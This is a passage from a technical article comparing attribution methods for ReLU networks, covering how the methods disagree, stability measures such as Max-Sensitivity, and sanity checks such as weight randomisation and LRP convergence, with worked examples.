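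The methods disagreed severely on news text. With k = 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement between the gradient and Gradient×Input was higher, at 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random maps. These results come from an LSTM, so they are weak evidence about ReLU networks.

On ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, no better than random. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the difference, since the first pair scored superpixels (regions of an image) and the second scored individual pixels.

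That may be right, but the comparison changes the methods as well as the features. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, while Integrated Gradients measures contribution and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity. The superpixels also came from hand-made outlines of objects, so a typical photograph has only a few to rank. Isolating the effect of feature size would require comparing the same two methods at both sizes.

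### How practitioners choose between conflicting maps

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when maps conflict. In the 2024 journal version, 25 people took part, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also given interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of maps for the COMPAS network's predictions, said how much the maps in each pair agreed, and chose which one they would rely on.

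In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the maps mostly or completely disagreed. This does not show how common disagreement is, because the researchers selected the examples. They write in the main text that they chose examples with high disagreement, but in an appendix they write that they chose those with the highest rank correlation, which would favour agreement.

The participants' impressions fit the measurements. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients saw disagreement.

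When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and Gradient×Input only 7 per cent. In 38 per cent of cases, they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33 per cent).
- One map fitted their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data (23 per cent).

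None of these reasons involves checking the map against the network. Participants can even choose between nearly identical maps because one method's paper is newer. Those who chose Integrated Gradients mostly cited its paper, including its claimed improvements over Gradient×Input, although the two methods usually agree closely on this kind of data.

Relying on intuition is riskier. One participant chose a map based on their belief that prior crimes and length of stay in jail were important for the prediction. If the network had relied on race instead, the same reasoning would have led the participant to reject the map that showed this.

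Of the 19 people who had used attribution methods and answered the question, 14 said they encounter disagreements between methods in their daily work. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and 5 had no clear way of deciding. Only 2 mentioned measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but it contains no evidence that the field has a shared procedure.

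### Do the methods measure the same quantity?

One participant said, more usefully, that the choice depends on whether the aim is to compare a defendant with some baseline person or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. Koenen and Wright, like Sarpong and Commey, turn this into a general reply to the disagreement problem, arguing that much of the disagreement is to be expected when methods measure different things. For example, Sarpong and Commey point out that the plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they matched.

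Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are correct. The gradient and Gradient×Input are both exactly correct for logistic regression's linear formula, yet Krishna and colleagues found that they disagreed there as well as on neural networks. The four gradient-based pairs that consistently disagreed on tabular data each consisted of a measure of sensitivity and a measure of contribution.

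The same division appears in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026). Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input had a correlation of at least 0.96 in each of the best model configurations, while in one of them the plain gradient had a correlation of −0.35 with Integrated Gradients. According to the paper, the high correlation between Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input does not establish that either map is faithful.

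To support their view that the baseline is mostly responsible, Koenen and Wright trained their own ReLU network on COMPAS. They again found low agreement when they compared the feature rankings for each defendant. When they instead correlated each feature's attributions across all defendants, the methods other than plain gradients agreed well.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a score is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For three inputs with x₂ equal to 1, 2 and 3, Integrated Gradients attributes 1, 2 and 3 to x₂ with a zero baseline, and −1, 0 and 1 with the mean as baseline. The two sets of attributions correlate perfectly across inputs because they differ by a constant 2. But for the input (1, 2), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2 with the zero baseline, and 1 and 0 with the mean, so the top feature changes from x₂ to x₁.

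This explains the disagreement but doesn't remove it. A defendant or judge sees the map for one case, where the shift can change which feature ranks first. Correlating across cases hides the differences that most of the interviewed data scientists said they cared about.

The reply also does not explain some low correlations. On ResNet-18, Krishna and colleagues found that the other pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed similarly strongly at the pixel level. These include the gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, and Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contribution. The same pairs had agreed well on the small tabular network.

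The number of linear regions probably explains the difference. If few ReLUs switch near the input, SmoothGrad resembles the plain gradient, but in a deep image classifier its noise can cross many regions with different gradients. The two methods then measure sensitivity over neighbourhoods of different sizes, so the choice between them depends on how large a change to a pixel one has in mind.

The other pair disagrees partly because one method is less accurate. Gradient×Input ignores any ReLUs that switch between the zero input and the image, which is why its attributions summed to 7 instead of 5 in the earlier example. When there is such a gap, Integrated Gradients with enough steps better measures contributions relative to the zero input.

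Two methods can have the same target and correlate highly but still differ in their top features. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline and the Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects almost equally well, but the Shapley-based methods were clearly better at identifying the features that mattered.

Two studies of medical recordings compare methods that all aim to measure an input's contribution or the effect of removing it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP (another name for Expected Gradients) agreed very strongly about which channels of a sleep recording matter most overall. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a match on individual moments would be, because averaging over many attributions can cancel their differences.

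*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection, used Kendall's tau to compare feature rankings. Gradient-based and removal-based rankings partly agreed, but DeepSHAP's differed from both. The paper attributes this to the methods' different assumptions. DeepSHAP also had the lowest Gini coefficient, at 0.185. By the usual definition, a low coefficient means that attributions are spread evenly, although the paper takes it as a sign that they are concentrated. If they were spread evenly, many features were nearly tied, and small numerical differences could reorder them.

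### One method with different settings

A single method can produce conflicting attribution maps when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, applied occlusion to one network and varied only the settings. The network was a U-Net, a convolutional design that normally uses ReLUs, and it detected floods by labelling each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background.

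For each patch they replaced, Schlegel and Hänsch measured the average drop in the probability of water across the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the patch itself. A positive attribution therefore means the patch supported the prediction of water elsewhere in the image, and a negative one means the patch weakened that prediction.

The patches were 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, on images 512 pixels wide. Larger patches received larger attributions, as expected, since each of the largest covered a sixteenth of the image. Larger patches also mixed different things together. For example, a large square over a narrow river includes both banks, so its single attribution cannot show whether the water or the land was responsible. Patches that followed the outlines in the image reduced this problem.

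The choice of replacement had more surprising effects. Schlegel and Hänsch compared five:

- the lowest value in the image channel
- the average value of background pixels
- a random value typical of the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers and large areas of water, replacing patches with the background average gave water positive attributions and background negative ones. Shuffling the pixels reversed both signs. Both maps were computed correctly, but they measure the network's dependence on different properties of the same patch. The background average removes the brightness that distinguishes water from land, while shuffling keeps the brightness and destroys the spatial arrangement.

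Using the lowest channel value as the replacement caused a different problem, because water looks dark in radar images and a very dark patch on land resembles it. The replacement added a misleading signal instead of just removing information, and the background had higher attributions than the water in the resulting maps for every group of images.

The background average, the random local value and the patch from another image produced similar maps. Most of the dataset is background, so random values and random patches usually look like background too. The three settings are therefore nearly the same replacement, and their similar maps should not be counted as three independent confirmations.

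Schlegel and Hänsch also tested faithfulness on 44 images. They altered regions in the order each map ranked them and tracked how well the predicted water still overlapped with the real water. With maps based on the lowest channel value, the overlap stayed near 0.8 at first, which suggests that the top-ranked regions weren't important to the network. Maps that ranked water above background did better. In the group with wide rivers, altering the 30 per cent of regions that the background-average maps ranked highest cut the overlap to about 0.3.

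No replacement was best for every kind of image, and the test itself also relies on one. When Schlegel and Hänsch first altered regions with random noise, the network labelled those regions as water whatever they had contained. They then replaced water with average background and background with average water instead, which suits a network with two classes but has no obvious equivalent for one with a thousand.

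These results give a baseline for comparing occlusion with any other method. If two reasonable replacements for the occluded pixels give maps with a rank correlation of 0.3, then a correlation of 0.3 between occlusion and Integrated Gradients is no evidence that the methods disagree more than two versions of occlusion do. Computing the baseline takes only one more run of occlusion, and the correlation between methods is hard to interpret without it.

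## Testing whether a map is stable

Running occlusion twice with different replacements is a stability test, because it changes a setting while keeping the image and the network the same. People test maps against four kinds of change, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

- Input noise: how much does the map change, on average, when the input changes slightly at random?
- Worst-case input change: how much could it change for any input within a given distance?
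- Settings: how much does it change with a new random seed, number of steps, patch size or baseline?
- Retraining: how much does it change when someone trains the same design again and gets different weights with about the same accuracy?

Nielsen and colleagues require that a small change to the input not alter the map much if the network's decision stays the same. They also want the map to change when an imperceptible alteration flips the decision. A stability test therefore has to record the prediction as well as the map.

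### A jump at the edge of a region

A small change in the input can greatly change a gradient map, as the network f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the earlier examples shows. At (1.01, 1) the ReLU inputs are 1.01 and 0.01, so both ReLUs are on, the score is 2.01 and the gradient is (1, 3). At (0.99, 1) the second input is −0.01, so its ReLU is off, the score is 1.98 and the gradient is (2, 2). The score falls by only 1.5 per cent, but x₂ goes from three times as important as x₁ to equally important, even though both gradient maps are exact.

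A ReLU's output is continuous and only its slope jumps, so whether a method's map jumps depends on how the method uses the slope. These are the maps for the two inputs, calculated with the formulas given earlier:

| Method | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε with ε near 0 | (1.01, 3.00) | (1.98, 2.00) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.01, 2.00) | (0.99, 0.99) |
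| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0.5) | (1.33, 0.68) | (1.32, 0.66) |
| Occlusion with zero | (2.01, 3.00) | (1.98, 2.97) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.34, 1.34) | (1.32, 1.33) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | (1.01, 1.00) | (0.99, 0.99) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | (0.02, 6.01) | (3.94, 3.98) |

Occlusion subtracts one score from another, and scores don't jump, so its map can't either. Integrated Gradients is usually stable too, because a small change in the input only slightly shifts the point where the line from the baseline crosses an edge. It fails here with a zero baseline because the edge, x₁ = x₂, passes through (0, 0), so the lines from there to (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1) lie entirely on opposite sides of it. In a network without biases, every edge passes through zero, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline jumps wherever Gradient×Input does.

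The LRP rules differ in how they treat a ReLU whose input is just above zero. At (1.01, 1), the second ReLU receives 1.01 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 0.01. The ε rule divides each contribution by this sum, so it splits a relevance of −0.01 into −1.01 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. The γ rule with γ = 1 first doubles the positive contribution, which raises the divisor to 1.02 and keeps the shares small, at about −0.02 and +0.01.

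With α = 2 and β = −1, the same ReLU makes the only negative contribution to the score, so it receives the entire negative share, −2.01, however small its output is. Adding a constant, called a stabiliser, to the divisors prevents this. With a stabiliser of 0.5, the last row becomes (2.54, 2.59) and (2.51, 2.54).

### Measuring the change

The most common measure is Max-Sensitivity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019). If R(x) is the map at input x, and r is a radius,

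Max-Sensitivity = the largest ‖R(y) − R(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector, usually the square root of the sum of squares. A local Lipschitz estimate divides by how far the input moved:

Lipschitz estimate = the largest ‖R(y) − R(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same inputs.

The edge in the example is 0.007 away from (1.01, 1), so the gradient map's Max-Sensitivity is 0 for any smaller radius and 1.41 for a slightly larger one. The Lipschitz ratio for the two inputs in the table is 1.41/0.02, or 71. For two inputs 0.002 apart on either side of the edge, the ratio is 707, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Yeh and colleagues prefer Max-Sensitivity because it stays finite whenever the attributions are finite.

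Max-Sensitivity in this form doubles if every attribution doubles, so we can't use it to compare methods whose maps have different scales. Dividing by ‖R(x)‖ fixes that and gives 1.41/3.16 = 0.45 in the example. If the two maps have equal length, this relative version is 0 for identical maps, 1.41 for orthogonal maps and 2 for opposite maps.

A test on a real network could go as follows.

1. Choose a radius and a number of random changes, such as 50 per image.
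2. Compute the map for the original image and for each changed copy, always for the same class and with the same settings.
3. Set aside copies for which the predicted class changed, and report how many there were.
4. Record the average and the largest relative change.
5. Compute the map of the unchanged image again with a new random seed. If a method uses random samples, some of its apparent instability comes from the sampling.

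The radius should match a change that the application has to tolerate, such as sensor noise, image compression or the measurement error in each column of a table. For images with 256 brightness levels, a shift of one or two levels is a reasonable minimum. Results for several radii are more informative than a result for one, because the gradient's Max-Sensitivity can jump from zero to its full value at a single distance.

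The largest change in a random sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 input values, so random noise rarely points in the worst direction. Published values of Max-Sensitivity usually come from sampling, so they are better evidence about input noise than about the worst case.

### Shattered gradients and fragile maps

Deep networks have many more edges near each input, and the effects of crossing them accumulate. The gradient is a sum over paths from the input to the score, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose 95 per cent of the ReLUs that are on for one image are also on for a slightly different one, independently in each layer. After 20 layers, about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰) of the paths that contribute for the first image also contribute for the second. After 50 layers, about 8 per cent do.

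Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) called this effect shattering in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They showed that in plain feed-forward ReLU networks, the correlation between gradients at different inputs decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. The correlation decays far more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Their theory describes untrained networks with random weights, so it explains why gradient maps tend to be noisy but doesn't predict how noisy a particular trained classifier's maps will be.

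In 2019, two papers drew attention to the worst case. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, showed that an image's attribution map could change substantially while the image looked the same to a person and received the same prediction. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, by Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, traced the problem to the curvature of the network's output. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, so in a ReLU network all of it lies at the edges of regions.

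Both papers studied deliberately constructed inputs, so they show what can happen to a map but not what ordinary noise does to it. Their results matter most when someone has a reason to mislead the map's reader, such as a company trying to convince an auditor that its model ignores race.

### Averaging and softened gates

One remedy for the jump is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. At (1, 1), SmoothGrad gives (1.5, 2.5) if the noise is small and symmetric, because half of the copies fall on each side of the edge. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, its map would move only from (1.47, 2.53) to (1.53, 2.47) between the two inputs in the table. Those figures assume unlimited copies. With 50 copies, each attribution has a random error of about 0.07, which is larger than the difference between the two maps.

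Another remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed this as a defence against manipulation. The replacement removes the edges but also changes the scores, so the map explains a slightly different network.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, avoid this by changing only the backward pass. In an ordinary backward pass, each ReLU multiplies the signal by 1 if its sum z was positive and by 0 otherwise. Their method multiplies by Φ(z/τ) instead, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This factor is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z increases and 0 as z decreases. The temperature τ sets how quickly it changes. With their default τ of 0.6, the factors for z = 0.01 and z = −0.01 are 0.507 and 0.493 rather than 1 and 0.

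Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, causes similar jumps when two values are nearly tied. The ordinary backward pass sends the whole signal to the largest value. The softened version divides the signal among all the values in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the value and τ = 0.3. For two values of 1.01 and 1.00, the shares are 51 and 49 per cent.

The formula can be justified in terms of noise. If z varies normally around its actual value with standard deviation τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the ReLU is on. In the worked network, the softened maps are (1.40, 2.41) at (1.01, 1) and (1.41, 2.39) at (0.99, 1). SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.42 would converge to exactly these maps, because that noise makes both sums vary with standard deviation 0.6. In deeper networks the match is only approximate, because it relies on the ReLUs switching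 independently. But softened gates need only one backward pass and no random samples. On ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues computed maps for ten images in 0.10 seconds with softened gates, compared with 2.6 seconds with SmoothGrad.

They tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing pixels by about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or two to three brightness levels. These are the averages for ResNet-50, with Max-Sensitivity in its relative form:

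| Method | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.952 | 83.3 | 0.241 | 0.275 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.639 | 66.9 | 0.331 | 0.364 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.788 | 66.8 | 0.244 | 0.350 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.982 | 73.2 | 0.201 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.400 | 69.1 | 0.233 | 0.344 |
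| Softened gates | 0.119 | 6.0 | 0.389 | 0.420 |
| SmoothGrad with softened gates | 0.220 | 8.1 | 0.326 | 0.352 |

The gradient map changed by almost its own length under noise that few people would notice. GradientSHAP's value is close to that for unrelated maps, probably in part because the method draws random baselines. Random sampling probably also explains why adding SmoothGrad's noise to softened gates made the maps less stable.

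Infidelity is the mean squared error from using the map to predict how the score will change. It depends on the map's scale, because doubling every attribution doubles the predicted changes. Satkiewicz and colleagues multiply each map by its best-fitting factor before scoring it, so the gap between 83.3 and 6.0 doesn't come from scale. However, their test alters whole patches by large random amounts, which favours a map that describes a neighbourhood over one that describes a single point.

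The two correlations test whether areas with larger attributions matter more to the score. Softening the plain gradient raised both by about 0.15, but softening the gradients inside SmoothGrad made no clear difference on ResNet-50 and lowered the Monotonicity Correlation by 0.075 on VGG11, another ReLU network. Softening the gradients inside FusionGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights as well as the image, lowered the Faithfulness Correlation by 0.039 on ResNet-50.

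More softening made the maps more stable but less faithful. Raising the ReLU temperature on ResNet-50 from 0.6 to 1 reduced Max-Sensitivity from 0.119 to 0.105, but it also reduced Faithfulness Correlation from 0.389 to 0.331. On VGG11, making the max pooling almost hard again raised Max-Sensitivity from 0.212 to 0.555 but improved Infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1.

The gain in stability is too large to dismiss, but the method's inventors ran the tests and chose its settings. They did not compare the method with LRP or study whether the maps help people. On a transformer, which they tested without extra softening, the modified map was slightly less stable than the gradient (1.066 against 1.034). This suggests that the softened ReLUs and pooling caused the improvement on the other networks.

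### How LRP compares

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does include LRP in its comparison. On VGG-16, a ReLU network, the most stable method was a gradient with a similar soft gate, Φ(μ/σ − 1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a ReLU's sum under input noise. Subtracting 1 reduces the signal through any ReLU that noise might switch off. The method's Max-Sensitivity was 0.278, lower and so more stable than Grad-CAM++ at 0.314. A separate group therefore also found that soft gates make gradients stable.

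The most complete results are for ViT-B/16, a transformer that doesn't use ReLUs, so they are only suggestive for ReLU networks. On 200 images, Max-Sensitivity was 1.290 for the gradient, 0.597 for SmoothGrad, 0.300 for LRP-γ and 0.166 for LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = −1 and a stabiliser of 0.5. The stabiliser may account for much of the last result, since the same rule without one was the least stable in the table for the worked network. A variant of LRP-αβ that the researchers had tuned to concentrate on the main object scored 0.729, so it is hard to judge a rule's stability without knowing its settings.

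AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, was the most faithful method but not the most stable. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels, it did best at finding pixels that mattered, but its Max-Sensitivity was 0.456.

### Training the network again

A map can be stable under input noise and still depend on randomness in training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured this dependence by training networks in pools of 100. Within a pool, they varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, the dropout pattern (which units are randomly switched off during training), or all three. They used small ReLU networks for three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a convolutional ReLU network, for two image datasets.

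They then took the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in the pool, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each pair that predicted the same class for an input, they measured how many of the top 5, 10, 20 or 25 per cent of features the two maps shared. Comparing only matching predictions matters because networks with similar accuracy can classify the same input differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least two of the similarly accurate networks predicted different classes for up to about half of the test images.

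On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between maps more than changing the data order or dropout did. This held for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP. Occlusion's map can't jump at the edge of a linear region, so the pattern probably reflects real differences in what the networks learned rather than noisy gradients.

The differences were weaker on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that chance agreement is more likely when the top 10 per cent contains about 307 values. That reason doesn't hold, because two random selections of 10 per cent share a tenth of their members on average however many features there are. The researchers also used one network design for tables and another for images, so their results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

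As with fine-tuning, low overlap after retraining may accurately reflect a difference between the networks, but it limits the conclusions that one map can support. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a scan needs the map for that classifier, but a researcher who wants to know which features predict the disease should not rely on a single training run. For that purpose, Apicella and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of several networks and reporting how much the maps vary, or how often each feature appears among the top k.

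### What stability cannot establish

Yeh and colleagues warn that reducing sensitivity may move a map towards an uninformative constant one, which would have a perfect Max-Sensitivity of zero. The LRP-αβ results for ViT-B/16 show that the concern is realistic, since the most stable map also kept more of its ranking than any other when the researchers gave the network random weights. One check that takes little computation is to compare the maps of different photographs. If they differ by only 0.15 in relative terms, a Max-Sensitivity of 0.12 under noise is not a good result, because noise can change a map almost as much as a different photograph does.

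Making a map more stable doesn't always make it less accurate. According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing a map over nearby inputs lowers its Max-Sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't worsen its Infidelity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real conflict is between describing the network at one point and describing it over a neighbourhood.

This holds in the worked network. At (1.01, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the score by +0.10, and lowering it by 0.1 changes the score by −0.19. The exact derivative, 1, predicts the first change correctly but is off by 0.09 on the second. The averaged derivative, 1.5, is off by 0.05 and 0.04, which roughly halves the total squared error. For changes smaller than 0.01, the exact derivative has no error.

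A map has to be unstable for some purposes, such as showing people how to change a decision about them. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no attribution method can always point to a change that works and also vary continuously with the input.

A network with two ReLUs shows why. Suppose a lender scores applicants with ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the distance of x from zero, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. Applicants can change x by up to 1.5 in either direction. Someone at −0.9 can only succeed by lowering x, so the attribution must be negative. It must be positive at 0.9, where only raising x works. If the attribution changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though a change of 1 or less would be enough.

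The gradient of this score jumps from −1 below zero to +1 above it, and it gives correct advice on both sides. One way around the theorem, which Fokkema and colleagues discuss, is to give the applicant a set of attributions instead of one. Someone at zero would then learn that either direction works.

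## Checking that the map depends on what the network learned

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would do well on all the stability tests above. Its output changes little when the image changes little, and retraining the network has no effect on it because it never uses the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to the maps of some attribution methods. People can easily miss this because an outline of the right object looks like a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed damaging the network and checking whether the map changes.

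### Randomising the weights or the labels

Their main test starts at the output and works down through the layers:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

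A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, to find which layers the map depends on. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network of the same design until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If maps of CT scans stayed the same after the network was retrained on shuffled diagnoses, they could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

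The tests covered Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that the researchers randomised in 17 stages, and small ReLU networks for digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient map changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, and its maps hardly changed when the weights changed. On an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

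A programming error exaggerated this result. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were random. But in their own tests, the maps also stayed the same after they randomised the last layer, so the method does ignore the layer that decides the class.

For other methods, whether they pass depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. But on Inception v3, its maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of Guided Backpropagation when measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the local averages and patterns of two images, and is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

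Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation of their absolute attributions also stayed high, but the correlation of their signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, random gradients of 1.2, −0.7, −0.5 and 0.8 give the attributions 0, 0, −0.45 and 0.8. As with the black ball earlier, the black pixels get zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the bright area remains visible and only the signs are random.

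Even the plain gradient can show edges in an image when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Across a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant and changes only where the image does. Some of the structure in a map therefore comes from the network's design and would be there even with random weights.

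### Why some backward rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found that most versions of LRP share the weakness of Guided Backpropagation, and explained why. LRP passes relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix. Each column of the matrix lists the shares of one unit's relevance that go to the units below. Under the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so no entry is negative.

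In a simple example, each layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). An explanation of "cat" starts at the top layer with relevance (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.720, 0.280) | (0.560, 0.440) |
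| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) |
| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333) |

After ten layers, the maps for cat and dog are the same to three decimals. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the columns (0.72, 0.28) and (0.56, 0.44), which lie between the original two because each is a mixture of them with no negative weights. Each further layer narrows the gap between the columns. In the limit, all columns point in one direction (the product has rank 1), so the relevance at the top changes only the overall scale of the map. Software usually removes this difference in scale too, because it rescales maps for display.

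Sixt and colleagues prove this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. In their simulations, convergence was exponentially fast. The maps still differ from one image to another because the shares depend on the activations in each layer. A map can therefore follow the contours of a photograph closely while containing almost no information about the class.

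Negative entries can prevent the collapse. A matrix with the columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) turns every vector by 45 degrees, so two maps that start at right angles stay at right angles after any number of such layers. The gradient and the version with softened gates both use signed weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Sixt and colleagues tested real networks by putting pairs of random relevance vectors into a late layer, passing both back toward the input and measuring the angle between the results. They used 200 images for each of three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Under every backward rule except LRP-ε and DeepLIFT, the vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction), although one αβ setting converged less on VGG-16.

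| Rule | Does the relevance converge? |
|---|---|
| LRP-ε with ε near 0 | No. It matches Gradient×Input. |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | Yes, and among the fastest. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation use the same rule. |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | Yes, despite some negative entries. |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = −4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50. |
| LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones | On VGG-16, the class can rescale areas of the map but not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the whole map converges. |
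| DeepLIFT | No. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. |

When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing of positive and negative relevance from DeepLIFT, it also converged, which supports their explanation. Under the αβ rule, even larger values of α, with β correspondingly more negative, prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. They did not test LRP-γ, which keeps some negative entries but approaches the first αβ rule as γ grows. Large values of γ should therefore weaken the influence of the class.

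### Swapping the class

Readers can check for this problem without damaging the network by computing two maps of the same image, one for the predicted class and one for another class. This is called the Random Logit test if the second class is chosen at random. In the experiments of Sixt and colleagues, the rules that converge gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, they used LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 to compute maps for the classes Persian cat and King Charles spaniel, and the difference between the maps was close to zero everywhere.

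People may have overlooked the problem because the usual test images contain a single object. A map that outlines a dog looks right whether or not it depends on the "dog" logit. A photograph of a dog next to a cat, or a scan with two different abnormalities, is a much better test. The defect may not matter for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, in which local features predict the disease and little in the image is evidence for anything else.

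Maps for two classes can be very similar even when the attribution method works properly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, warns that a class shared by both explanations can dominate both maps. Maps for two breeds of dog should also be similar, because the network probably uses many of the same features for both. The method with the lowest similarity is therefore not necessarily the best, and Satkiewicz and colleagues report Random Logit scores but exclude them from their ranking of methods.

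### Objections to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that these tests rank methods in almost the reverse order of a test that blurs parts of the image. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions and measured how far the network's output for the class fell. It fell further when the patches were chosen using Guided Backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen using the gradient, Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients. Some of these researchers helped to invent LRP, but their reasons can be checked independently.

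One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

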